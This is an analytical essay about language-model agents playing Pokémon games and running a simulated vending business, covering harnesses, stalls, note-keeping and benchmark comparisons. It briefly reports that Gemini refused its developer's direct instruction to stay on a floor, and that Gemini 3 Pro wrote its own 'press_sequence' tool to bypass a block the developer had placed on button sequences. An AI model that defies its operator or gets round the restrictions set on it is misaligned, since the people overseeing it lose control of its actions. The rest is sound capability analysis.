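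Gemini got so stuck in the Rocket Hideout that Zhang directly told it to stay on the floor and solve the maze. According to Bradshaw's post, Gemini refused and left the floor. Zhang had also noticed that it hallucinated when planning routes between floors, so he edited the prompt to discourage such plans. On 14 April he gave Gemini the pathfinder, which solved the maze in one attempt.

The pathfinder was the same model, so Gemini could evidently solve the maze, but the pathfinder approached it differently. A player that picks only its next few steps has to walk away from the staircase with no immediate sign that this is right, while the direct way looks better at every turn. A planner that works out the entire route can see where the detour ends. *Gemini 2.5* supports this reading, noting that the model can manage such puzzles if told to solve them all at once, provided the context isn't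 too long. But the pathfinder also started without the player's failed attempts and mistaken plans in its context, so we can't tell from this episode how much each difference helped.

In the terms used for Claude, a topological trap leads to a failure to change strategy. The staircase is the right goal, but Gemini can reach it only by an indirect route. The short route that tempted Claude in Mt. Moon was the same kind of trap.

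### Long histories

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, so Zhang could have let it keep much more of its history. He has it write summaries to reduce the number of tokens it has to process. Keeping the context short also helped because when it grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of coming up with new plans.

*Gemini 2.5* calls this observation anecdotal. It reports neither a count of the repeated actions nor a comparison of otherwise identical runs with long and short histories. The causation may also run partly in reverse, since an agent that is already stuck will build up a long history full of repeated actions.

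Length can't be the only factor, because the pathfinder often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and still solved mazes. The difference may be that a long record of the model's own play is full of examples to copy, which a long description of a maze lacks. OpenAI's o3 seems to have had the same problem in *Research Notes*.

Google DeepMind distinguishes between finding facts in a long context, which Gemini did well, and using that context for reasoning in many steps. But in its own benchmark results, Gemini also had some trouble finding the right information in very long contexts. On MRCR-V2, which tests whether a model can keep track of eight similar items in a long text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million. A model with this weakness will also struggle to find the one observation that disproves its plan.

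Harness designers therefore face a tradeoff in how often to summarise. Frequent summaries leave the model less of its own behaviour to imitate, but each one can lose a correction or turn a guess into a fact. Rare summaries preserve the original observations for longer, but they also leave many more examples of the agent's mistakes in the context.

### Agent panic

When its Pokémon were low on health or on power points, which limit how often they can use their moves, Gemini repeatedly wrote that it had to heal the team or escape at once, typically with DIG or ESCAPE ROPE, an item with the same effect. Its reasoning got visibly worse during these stretches. Sometimes it stopped using the pathfinder entirely, even though a direct route out would have been most useful then. Google DeepMind calls this "agent panic", and it happened often enough that viewers learned to recognise it.

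The name describes how the text reads, and *Gemini 2.5* says only that the model *simulates* panic. The account doesn't require Gemini to feel anything. When every recent turn in the context repeats the need to escape, the model may give less weight to its instructions about tools, much as the hunt for TEA drew its attention away from the vending machine.

The link between panic and poor reasoning is also only a correlation that observers noticed. Teams run low on health deep inside caves, after long fights and wrong turns, where any player is more likely to make mistakes. To test whether panic itself makes Gemini's reasoning worse, someone would have to give it the same maze with a healthy team and with a weak one. Still, the difficulty of a maze does not easily explain why Gemini forgot its pathfinder, since the tool is meant for difficult mazes.

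Healing is a sensible goal when the team really is about to faint. It becomes goal fixation when Gemini pursues it regardless of how much progress it loses, for instance by using Dig to leave a cave it has nearly crossed.

### Four hours on Cycling Road

Gemini was capable of long, sensible efforts. In another run, it lost to Misty, the second gym leader, whose Pokémon are Water types. It then spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that are strong against Water. It earned no badge in that time, but each level brought it closer to one, and it won the rematch after the two had gained about 25 levels in total.

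Gemini also got out of a trap that the harness had helped create. Cycling Road is a slope that constantly pushes the player south. Gemini landed on one of two squares there that are blocked on every side except the north. A player can only leave these squares by pressing buttons in quick succession, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses that made this impossible.

Gemini spent four hours, or about 550 actions at its earlier pace, trying to escape. It tried walking, ESCAPE ROPE and DIG, none of which work there. Then it thought of FLY, which takes the player to any town they have already visited. Players normally use it for travel rather than escape, and *Gemini 2.5* argues that Gemini can't have learned the trick from training, because the situation never arises in the ordinary game.

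Gemini was no better informed here than it was about the TEA, but its mistakes were much easier to detect. The game shows immediately when DIG fails, and there is nowhere else on the square to look. The goal of getting off the square was also correct, so repeating it in the goals and summaries did no harm. Each failed method left fewer options to try.

A single escape doesn't show that Gemini would reliably keep inventing methods. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later game, Gemini made most of its new tools early in a stall, then stopped after about 500 turns and went back to repeating itself. On Cycling Road, Gemini was also lucky to have already taught FLY to one of its Pokémon. Without FLY, it could not have left the square, however well it reasoned.

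## Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7: longer stalls, then a finished game

Four more Claude models played on Hershey's stream in 2025 but got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet. They reached the hard places faster, then stopped either in the Team Rocket Hideout, the villains' base with the spinning floor tiles, or outside the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. Claude Opus 4.5 took over late in the year and got past both. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, where 3.7 Sonnet had needed about 18,000 actions, and later won all eight badges. But it also had the longest stalls seen on the stream up to then.

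Those stalls were long partly because the model was better, so the developer let its run continue longer. Claude 3.7's run 2 ended at 35,000 actions, which limited how long it could stall, while Opus 4.5 was still playing at 230,000 steps.

| Place | Model | Length | What Claude got wrong | What ended the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erika's Gym | Opus 4.5 | About 8,000 steps | Looked for an open path when it had to cut down a tree | Left, came back and found the tree |
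| Silph Co., an office building | Opus 4.5 | Just over 50,000 steps | Thought items on the ground were worthless | Picked up the key on a random visit |
| Cinnabar Mansion | Opus 4.5 | About 112,000 steps | Recorded the wrong effects for switches | Found the key, apparently by luck |
| Victory Road | Opus 4.5 | About two weeks | Didn't recognise the switch a boulder has to land on | A reset for Opus 4.6 |
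| Victory Road | Opus 4.6 | Months | The same | A reset for Opus 4.7 |

### A tree in plain view

To reach Erika's Gym, the player has to use CUT on a tree. Claude knew that CUT was involved, but for about four days it circled the top of the building, trying to walk through solid walls and cut through the roof. At one point the right tree was clearly visible on the screen, but Claude was looking for an open path and walked past it. Minutes later, after giving up that search, it noticed the tree on its way back.

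Claude eventually left to do the Team Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. Cutting down the tree didn't require anything from the hideout, so the difference was probably that Claude's context no longer contained page after page about looking for a way around.

### Seeing what it was looking for

Claude spent about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps at one spot in the hideout. It was trying to reach an elevator to its right, but the only way there began with two spinning tiles to its left. It visited the spot dozens of times, and a viewer who had watched the stream for most of a year thought Claude noticed the tiles on fewer than five of those visits. It also kept trying to step onto some green boxes as if they were spinning tiles, though it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere.

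Meanwhile, after hours of searching, Claude mistook a pair of tables for elevator doors and announced, "I FOUND THE ELEVATOR!" Near the spinning tiles, it mistook a grey wall for the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier.

The viewer concluded that the closer Claude thought it was to its goal, the more it hallucinated the thing it wanted and the less it noticed anything else. This resembles inattentional blindness in people. In a well-known experiment, people watching a basketball video fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. The viewer's explanation was that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of its input against one another, screens out whatever seems irrelevant to the goal, and that Claude doesn't choose to ignore things.

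Nobody has tested this by looking inside the model. A simpler explanation might be enough. If the last few hundred lines of the context are about an elevator, "elevator" becomes a likely description of any ambiguous patch of pixels. Claude also spends most of its time near things it can't find, so viewers would see most of its mistakes there even if it made them at the same rate everywhere. The green boxes are the best evidence for a real link, because Claude misread them near the goal but could read them elsewhere.

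The harness may have made the tiles harder to notice. Joshua Levine, a commenter who quotes the stream's list of changes for Opus 4.5, reports that Hershey marked spinning tiles as impassable for the walking tool, so that a planned walk wouldn't run onto one by accident. The harness also began waiting for the character to stop spinning before it took the next screenshot. Both changes made the maze easier overall, but the first labelled the only way forward as an obstacle.

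### A key on the floor and doors that change

In Silph Co., the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 was more convinced than any other Claude that items on the ground were worthless. It usually failed to see them, even though the harness put a small text label on each one. The few times it saw the key, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It spent weeks rechecking the floors, and the stall took more steps than the run up to that point.

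This persistent false belief was hard to correct because Claude could only have learned that the items mattered by picking them up, and the belief gave it no reason to do so. Viewers had mostly given up hope by the time it took the key, and nobody knows why it finally did.

The next obstacle was the Safari Zone, which viewers had dreaded. Claude searched it systematically using its notes and finished in about 8,000 steps, but left the gold teeth behind. It then reached the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where its notes caused problems.

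Pressing a switch in the mansion opens some barriers and closes others, so a note that a door is open is true only until the next press, unless it also records the switch positions. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which press had caused which change, and it kept writing down wrong conclusions. Correcting one line about having crossed the mountain might have been enough in Mt. Moon, but a correction in the mansion wouldn't have helped for long because the model would soon have written another mistake. When Opus 4.5 found the key that opens the next gym, the viewer compared the achievement to infinite monkeys finally typing Shakespeare.

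The comparison with anterograde amnesia fits the mansion well. Someone who remembers the last half hour can keep track of a few doors without thinking about it, while Claude had to record each change correctly in its notes before the harness cleared its history. Amnesia might also explain Claude's patience. The viewer suggested that Claude doesn't get bored because it can't remember enough of what it has done. But a person with amnesia can keep photographs as well as notes, whereas Claude could save only text until Opus 4.7, so it had to describe anything it would need to recognise later.

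### Could Claude see the switch?

That limitation mattered in Victory Road, where each puzzle requires the player to push a boulder onto a switch that looks like a round mark on the floor. Opus 4.5 reached the area after roughly 200,000 steps and Opus 4.6 after about 30,000, and both got stuck there.

Viewers disagree about why. According to the more common account, the two models couldn't see the switch. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles have many more possible positions, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 saw the switches easily and finished the game.

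Another regular viewer disagrees, and says Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different and considered several explanations. Usually it decided the tile was an item and moved on, because it gave items low priority. At other times it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration". Occasionally it considered finding the right tile before pushing anything, but then it saw a ladder, dropped the idea and went back to bumping into walls to check for invisible doors. A child who has got this far knows what items look like, so a strange mark that isn't an item would be the obvious place to put a boulder.

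The note that Opus 4.6 deleted is the best evidence for this second view. While Claude had a written description of the switch, it did better on the following puzzles. If it could find a switch from a description, the screenshot must have contained enough information. The evidence is thin, though, because it depends on one viewer's memory.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. The higher limit can't explain the difference, because a Game Boy screen is only 160 by 144 pixels, far below even the old limit. Opus 4.7 must have got better at interpreting small pictures.

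Its reasoning about the boulders was still slow. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots both showed that the switch was to the left, but it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. The two accounts may therefore both be right. The earlier models could have worked out what the mark was, but they were bad at that kind of reasoning and even worse at retaining the answer. A model that recognises a switch on sight doesn't need to work out what it is or retain the answer.

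Other models lose good notes too. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a FireRed run by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 delivered Oak's Parcel and noted that it had done so. Sixteen minutes later, it rewrote its notes, dropped that line and restored its old goal of fetching the parcel. It walked back to redo the errand and lost about 470 turns.

Hu's prompt had told the model what to record and to update its notes whenever something important changed. Hu replaced this with a warning that the model would forget anything it left out, and let it decide the rest. In a new run the next day, K3 rewrote its notes 69 times instead of 160, kept almost three times as much text and correctly crossed off the errand. These were single runs with different starting Pokémon, so the new prompt may not fully explain the improvement. The fuller notes also preserved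 mistakes. K3 mistook some roadside trees for steps it could climb, recorded this as "hard-won" knowledge, and did not correct it whatever the screen showed.

### What had improved

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote plenty of notes but rarely seemed to read them, and viewers used to guess whether it would. Opus 4.5 could usually repeat a route once it had written it down. Opus 4.6 also drew general lessons from its failures. Its notes that Anthropic published include the observation that entering a maze of spinning tiles from different positions leads to different places, and the instruction "Try ALL entries". That advice would have helped Opus 4.5 in the Rocket Hideout.

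Some evidence suggests this improvement isn't limited to Pokémon. Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and let them summarise their own context as they searched. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large a budget it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests it gained nothing from the extra room, perhaps because its summaries left out what it needed. The newer models may also simply be better at searching.

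Opus 4.5 also noticed more often that it was repeating itself, and then tried something else. Viewers think Opus 4.7 is better still, though they base this on impressions rather than counts. A model can directly notice a repetition only if both occurrences are in its context window. Claude can therefore notice that it has bumped into the same corridor wall five times, but a full tour of Silph Co. could easily be too long to fit in the window, and then Claude has to learn from its notes that it has made the tour before.

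Smaller changes made the game go more smoothly. Opus 4.5 had never worked out that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, while Opus 4.7 could dodge trainers it saw on the screen. Opus 4.7 also planned ahead a little. After losing a close match to the player's rival, the last opponent in the game, it bought healing items before trying again. It won in May 2026.

### Leaving too early

Opus 4.5 would have saved time by leaving Erika's Gym sooner, but Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem. According to one viewer, it often abandoned a cave or building as soon as it ran into difficulty and went to do something else, useful or not. For example, it left Rock Tunnel for a move it didn't need. It also went back and forth between puzzles it could have solved one at a time, which meant repeatedly walking between them. In the step records, it frequently enters one dungeon and then completes tasks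 elsewhere before leaving the first for good.

The same viewer thought Opus 4.7's readiness to change tactics was a strength within a puzzle, where a new attempt takes only a few steps. Leaving the puzzle altogether is harder to recover from, because Claude has to travel back and may also have to rebuild its understanding from notes.

Leaving can still be worth it. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 had the Card Key but mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't see where to use the key. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem on a later visit. Claude had misread the scene there, as it had at Erika's Gym, and looking again corrected the mistake. In Rock Tunnel it had misread nothing important and only needed to keep going. Both situations involve the same long series of failures, so a rule such as "leave after 500 steps without progress" would help in Silph Co. but hurt in Rock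 Tunnel.

The move DIG makes leaving a cave especially tempting because it takes the player out instantly, but in a boulder cave it also resets the puzzles. Since Claude 3.7's time in Mt. Moon, viewers had watched successive Claude models use DIG when confused, then spend a long time redoing the progress they had just lost.

When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches DIG, it already had a full team, and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer considers this lucky. Another doubts that DIG would have ended the run, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved several more than once without much trouble. On this view, DIG would have wasted time, but better notes had made resets less dangerous.

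### How much credit the model deserves

Each model had one full run, and a few stalls can account for most of a run's steps. Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 steps stalled in Silph Co. and the mansion. Without those stalls, it would have reached Victory Road in roughly 40,000 steps, not far behind Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have avoided both stalls because it was better, but the gap would look much smaller if Opus 4.5 had happened to pick up the Card Key on its first visit.

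Hershey also changed the harness between models, giving Opus 4.7 a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. Neither tool seems to have been decisive. Opus 4.7 saw the switches in Victory Road without zooming, though it did zoom in to read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout.

The stored screenshots helped in small ways. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center, where Pokémon are healed, because the building had a blue roof and it expected a red one, as in later games. When it reached the shop, it compared the sign with its screenshot and worked out which building was which. The mistake came from its training, and no earlier Claude on the stream could have saved the picture it used to correct it.

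Opus 4.7 could also put more button presses into a single step, including several in a row to get through menus and dialogue. This makes its step counts lower than they would have been under the old rules. One viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6. The change may also have helped its play, since running from a wild Pokémon now took fewer steps and used less context.

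Other changes had removed help by the time of Opus 4.7, including the critic, some hints about the images and much of the general advice in the prompt. The win therefore isn't just a result of more support. But nobody has run the older models on the newest harness, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness.

Pokémon Red is among the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, and later Claude models referred to things they can only have read about, such as roughly where a cave's exit is or which floor of Silph Co. has the key. The models don't seem to have memorised the solutions to individual puzzles, which may be one reason the worst stalls happened inside puzzles.

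Claude's next known win came in June 2026, when Fable 5 finished FireRed off stream. Earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even with extra tools. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of steps or attempts, so the run may have included long stalls. In September, Claude had a supporting role in another system's run. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which picks from a list of choices and isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 helping it get past dead ends.

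It is easier to estimate how much Fable 5 relies on walkthroughs, because Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* tested it on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game almost entirely absent from its training data. The harness and 2,000-turn limit were the same as in Hu's FireRed run.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Times Fable 5 wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
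| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The fan-made game opens with a harder maze, as Hu acknowledges, so the missing walkthrough doesn't explain the whole difference. Fable 5 also updated its notes about as often as before, and it mostly wandered rather than walking in tight loops. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball emblem and wrote that the building looked like a Pokémon Center. But it was searching for a warehouse, so it kept going. More than a thousand turns later, it received a quest that led to that Pokémon Center. It wrote the destination in its notes, then walked back to the base where it had started. When the run ended, it was still guessing which staircase might lead to the town.

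## Same tools, different models: the Pokémon Crystal race and the PokéAgent Challenge

The harness on the Claude stream changed along with the models, so the stream's progress wasn't due to the models alone. In late 2025, Joel Zhang ran a more controlled comparison, described in his *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* (2025). He had Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, play Pokémon Crystal on his stream at the same time, with the same harness.

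Crystal is longer than Red or Blue. The player wins eight badges in one region and beats the Elite Four and the Champion, which ends the main story. After that, a second region has eight more badges and a hidden boss, a trainer called Red. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro did all of this in 17 days without losing a battle. It used 1.88 billion tokens, and the fight with Red took seven hours.

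Accounts differ on how far Gemini 2.5 Pro got. Diakov, describing a chart of the race, says it finished in 42,108 turns, compared with 24,178 for Gemini 3 Pro. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it earned only four badges and would need a projected 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens for the whole game.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more likely to have had four badges after 42,108 turns than to have finished the game. Finishing in that many turns on 15 billion tokens would mean about 356,000 tokens per turn, while Gemini 3 Pro used about 78,000. But 80aj's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025), a short summary of the race, reports that Gemini 3 Pro took half the turns and used 60% fewer tokens, which would mean 2.5 Pro used only about a quarter more tokens per turn. 80aj also reports that 2.5 Pro went in loops in the Olivine Lighthouse, which players usually reach soon after the fourth badge. The comparison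 probably ended when 2.5 Pro had played 42,108 turns, with most of the game left.

### Where the two models stalled

In a Hacker News discussion that alphabetting opened under the title *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, one person who had recently played Crystal commented on two places where a model had trouble. They were surprised by the trouble in the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower the player has to climb, because the way up had seemed obvious. They weren't surprised by the trouble in the Goldenrod Underground, a basement full of shutters, because they had got through it by trial and error without understanding it. These are only one player's impressions, but they suggest that the lighthouse stall had more to do with the model than with the game.

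Gemini 3 Pro also stalled. It lost hours in a loop because it assumed that the left and right buttons change the station on the game's radio, when up and down do. A single press of up or down could have corrected this persistent false belief. Quantum Zeitgeist describes such untested guesses as a frequent weakness of the model, along with ignoring hints from characters standing near a puzzle.

The harness partly caused another loop. In the eighth gym, the player pushes boulders into holes. Zhang's harness supplied text from the game's memory, but this text didn't show which boulders had already fallen. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the text for a long time before it used the screenshot, which showed that the boulders were gone, and moved on. Gemini 2.5 Pro had played Pokémon Blue about as well without images, but Gemini 3 Pro could use them to correct the text. Its vision was still far from reliable,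 though. Karten and colleagues cite Zhang's race as evidence that visual errors remained a dominant failure in both generations.

Gemini 3 Pro also modified the harness. Zhang had blocked complicated button sequences, which the model needed to rename its Pokémon. The harness let the model define new tools, so it wrote one called `press_sequence` that bypassed the block.

This makes it harder to call the race equal. Both models start with the same tools, but a model that writes good tools of its own soon has a better harness than its rival. In Pokémon Blue, Zhang had added a boulder solver himself when Gemini slowed down. When the harness lets a model build its own tools, some of the work the developer used to do becomes part of the model's performance.

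Some habits had barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro tended to finish one task before starting another, much as Claude 3.7 had either trained its team or moved forward, but not both at once. It would notice that it should rearrange its team, then put this off until it was already in a battle. It often got tool parameters wrong, although it usually corrected them. These habits slowed the run but didn't stop it.

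### The solution the model knew

Zhang's prompt instructed the models to rely on what they observed rather than on their training, much as his newcomer prompt for Pokémon Blue had. Google DeepMind suspected that the earlier prompt had also suppressed correct knowledge, and the Goldenrod Underground provided a test of this.

In the underground, switches open some shutters and close others. The player normally gets there after the seventh badge, so the model that struggled must have been Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang asked the model about the puzzle several times in a chat outside the game, and it gave the correct solution "significantly more often than not". He concluded that the prompt can hide what a model has learned in training.

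The chat differed from the game in other ways, however. In the chat, the model was asked directly about the puzzle, had little else in its context and only had to write an answer. During play, it had to recognise the room, recall the solution amid a long record of its own attempts and keep track of the switches while carrying it out. Keeping track of switches was enough on its own to hold up Claude Opus 4.5 in the Cinnabar Mansion.

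Someone would have to replay the room from the same saved game, with and without the instruction, to isolate its effect. A commenter in alphabetting's thread asked for this comparison. Another suspected that the model was only role-playing ignorance. A third proposed editing the game so that different switches open the way. A model working from memory would then fail, while one working from observation would do about as well as before.

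If Zhang is right, his harness partly caused the stall, because the prompt discouraged the model from using knowledge it had. The prompt wasn't necessarily a bad idea, since the newcomer prompt seems to have kept Gemini from hunting for the TEA a second time in Pokémon Blue.

Looking up facts outside the game carries a similar risk. When Karten and colleagues gave an agent access to a Pokémon wiki, it sometimes played worse because it found contradictory statements or followed advice for the wrong version of the game. The researchers therefore left the wiki out of their standard setup.

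### A map with blank areas

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player needs. Its harness was fairly minimal but included a good map and detailed prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run of Pokémon Blue, a shorter game, took 106,505 steps.

| Model | Game | Steps or turns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 106,505 | 813 hours |
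| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal, including the hidden boss | 24,178 | 17 days |

Readers can't use this table to rank the models, because the harnesses and step sizes differ, and a run of Crystal can count as complete either after the main story or only after the player defeats Red. Gemini 3 Pro's 17 days also include long waits, because Google's servers for the new model were often overloaded. On the project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang asks viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

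The table shows that models could finish these games in far fewer steps than the earliest winning run, and the map is probably one of the reasons. It starts blank, and the model is prompted to explore almost everything before doing anything else.

In Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 kept returning to the eastern wall, which its notes mentioned often. A map would have shown the wall and the ground in front of it as already seen, whether or not Claude had written anything down. It would also have shown blank areas elsewhere, where the next step could reveal something new, so Claude would have had a visible alternative to its usual loop through familiar rooms.

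The instruction to explore also affects when the model picks a goal. A model searching for an elevator tends to overlook everything else. If it maps the floor first, the spinning tiles are already in its record when it picks a destination, and a route planner can use them even if they initially lead away from the target.

A map helps less without instructions for using it, as the coloured squares in *Research Notes* showed. On the same harness, permanent labels on the map helped only slightly, though they stopped Claude from forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center.

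The developer of that harness later tried separating exploration from the goal. In *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, the player can call a second model that searches the area, talks to characters and looks for exits. The second model isn't told what the player is looking for, so it can't fixate on that goal. The developer found that this and several other additions helped somewhat but didn't make the models good at Pokémon.

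Maps also stop helping once they are full. After Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, Zhang left the stream running, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer thought its earlier exploration was hampering it, because there were no blank areas left to lead it towards the exit. An ordinary map of squares also doesn't show that the key on the floor matters or which switch changed a door. The boulders in Crystal's eighth gym were a similar problem, because the harness's data was out of date.

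By early 2026, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model than Gemini 3 Pro, had between them completed Crystal and Emerald. As of March, no open-source model had finished a Pokémon role-playing game.

### Changing the harness as well

Zhang varied only the model, while Karten and colleagues varied both the model and the harness in the PokéAgent Challenge, whose long-play track runs from the start of Pokémon Emerald to the first badge. They describe each system by what the model sees, which tools it has, how it stores memories, how it gets feedback on its decisions and whether it has had further training for the task. They then ran five models on their own harness and compared that harness with general-purpose coding agents.

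The game also keeps running while the model thinks, so long reasoning uses up time. On the public streams, by contrast, the emulator waits, and a model can reason for minutes about one step without adding to its step count.

| Player | Help | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | None | 1 h 22 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Team Deepest's harness | 2 h 4 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The organisers' harness | About 2 h 24 min on average |
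| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Without a harness, frontier models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in dialogue. This is a weak baseline, since a model with no memory beyond its current input is unlikely to finish a game that takes hours.

The coding agents are a fairer test. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built for writing software. Karten and colleagues connected them to the game with the same standard set of tools and gave them the map, the team and the contents of the bag. The agents still lost track over thousands of decisions and often made wrong assumptions about their progress. The same underlying models succeeded with the organisers' harness, so the model alone can't explain the stall.

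The two kinds of harness differ mainly in memory and feedback. The coding agents relied on their context windows, while the organisers' harness keeps a separate store of discoveries. In the organisers' harness, a sub-agent also checks that a goal is complete before the player moves on. When the player seems stuck, another sub-agent compares its situation with map data taken from the game.

A check like this might have helped Claude in Mt. Moon, where the critic had only Claude's own records. But the map data also gives the agent more information, so the comparison doesn't show how much an extra reviewer would help if it had only the player's records.

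Team Deepest's entry shows how much a harness can help a weaker model. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had often failed to find even simple paths when playing Pokémon Blue with Zhang's harness. Deepest used ordinary search code to plan routes over the squares the agent had seen. The team also gave the model a guidebook with instructions for each milestone and pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. The agent finished in 649 steps, the fewest of the six entries that reached the badge. It also finished sooner than Gemini 3 Flash did on average with the organisers' harness.

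Deepest also kept memories from only the latest ten turns, so that old information wouldn't build up. A wrong note could therefore mislead the model for ten turns at most. Discarding older memories would ruin most long runs, but here the guidebook already held the long-term plan. However, people had to work out that plan in advance, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would cope in a place the guidebook doesn't cover.

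Besides GPT's stubborn plans and Gemini's switching between goals, Karten and colleagues noticed a typical failure in Claude models, which they call a "memory corruption cascade". Once false information had entered their context, the models followed a wrong path for a long time. The researchers give no counts for these observations, and all three problems have occurred in more than one model family. Gemini's hunt for the TEA, for example, resembles the failure they describe in Claude.

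### What one race can establish

Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, even though both used the same harness and covered the same short stretch of the game. This gives some idea of how much luck matters. A full playthrough has many more places to get stuck, and a single stall can take up most of the run.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead was larger than that. It completed the whole game in fewer turns than 2.5 Pro probably spent winning four badges. The new model was therefore probably better at Crystal with this harness, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The projected 69 days extend 2.5 Pro's pace to the rest of the game, so any time lost in the lighthouse is counted several times. If 2.5 Pro had found the way up on its first attempt, the projection might have been much shorter.

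Repeating the race would be expensive. A commenter estimated the cost of Gemini 3 Pro's run at $22,560 by pricing every token as output. This is an upper limit because input tokens are cheaper. The developers of the three main streams each get free tokens for only one company's models. By late 2025, nobody had run Claude, Gemini and GPT through a full game on the same harness.

More runs wouldn't settle why Gemini 3 Pro was better, either. Some commenters suspected that it had trained on the widespread online discussions of Gemini 2.5 Pro's troubles with Pokémon. Crystal can't rule this out, since walkthroughs of it are widely available. A race between the two Gemini models on the fan-made game that Hu used with Claude Fable 5 would better test whether the newer model had learned to get unstuck or had only read about the places where people and models get stuck.

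## Vending-Bench: simulated shops that stop selling

In February 2025, the month Claude's stream opened to the public, the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). *Vending-Bench* tested nine language models on running a vending machine for weeks or months of simulated time. The simulation was new, so no model could have read a walkthrough of it. It was the first close analogue of the Pokémon stalls without graphics or mazes. The agent orders snacks, puts them in the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each task is easy on its own, but every model had runs that went wrong, and six of the nine had at least one run without a single sale.

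### The shop and its harness

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and e-mails them. GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about the real companies. Each order must include the products, quantities, delivery address and account number. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent receives an e-mail when they arrive. A sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper, then moves them into the machine. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

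Most tool calls move the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning.

The harness is simpler than those on the Pokémon streams and has no critic. It shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of the run and does not ask for a summary of older ones. To make up for this, the model has three kinds of external memory: a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it can search by meaning. If the model replies without using a tool, the harness sends a fixed sentence telling it to continue its mission by using its tools.

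A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. They also had one person do the job for five hours through a chat interface, with the same instructions and no prior knowledge of the task.

If a sale counts as a milestone, the benchmark measures stalls directly, because it records when each agent stopped selling.

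| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Share of the run completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 56% |
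| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 13% |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with a net worth more than two and a half times the human's. In its best run, it tracked how many units of each product were left and how fast they sold, and it noticed that sales rise at weekends, which the human missed. Sonnet evidently could run the shop, so lack of business sense doesn't explain why it sold nothing in its worst run.

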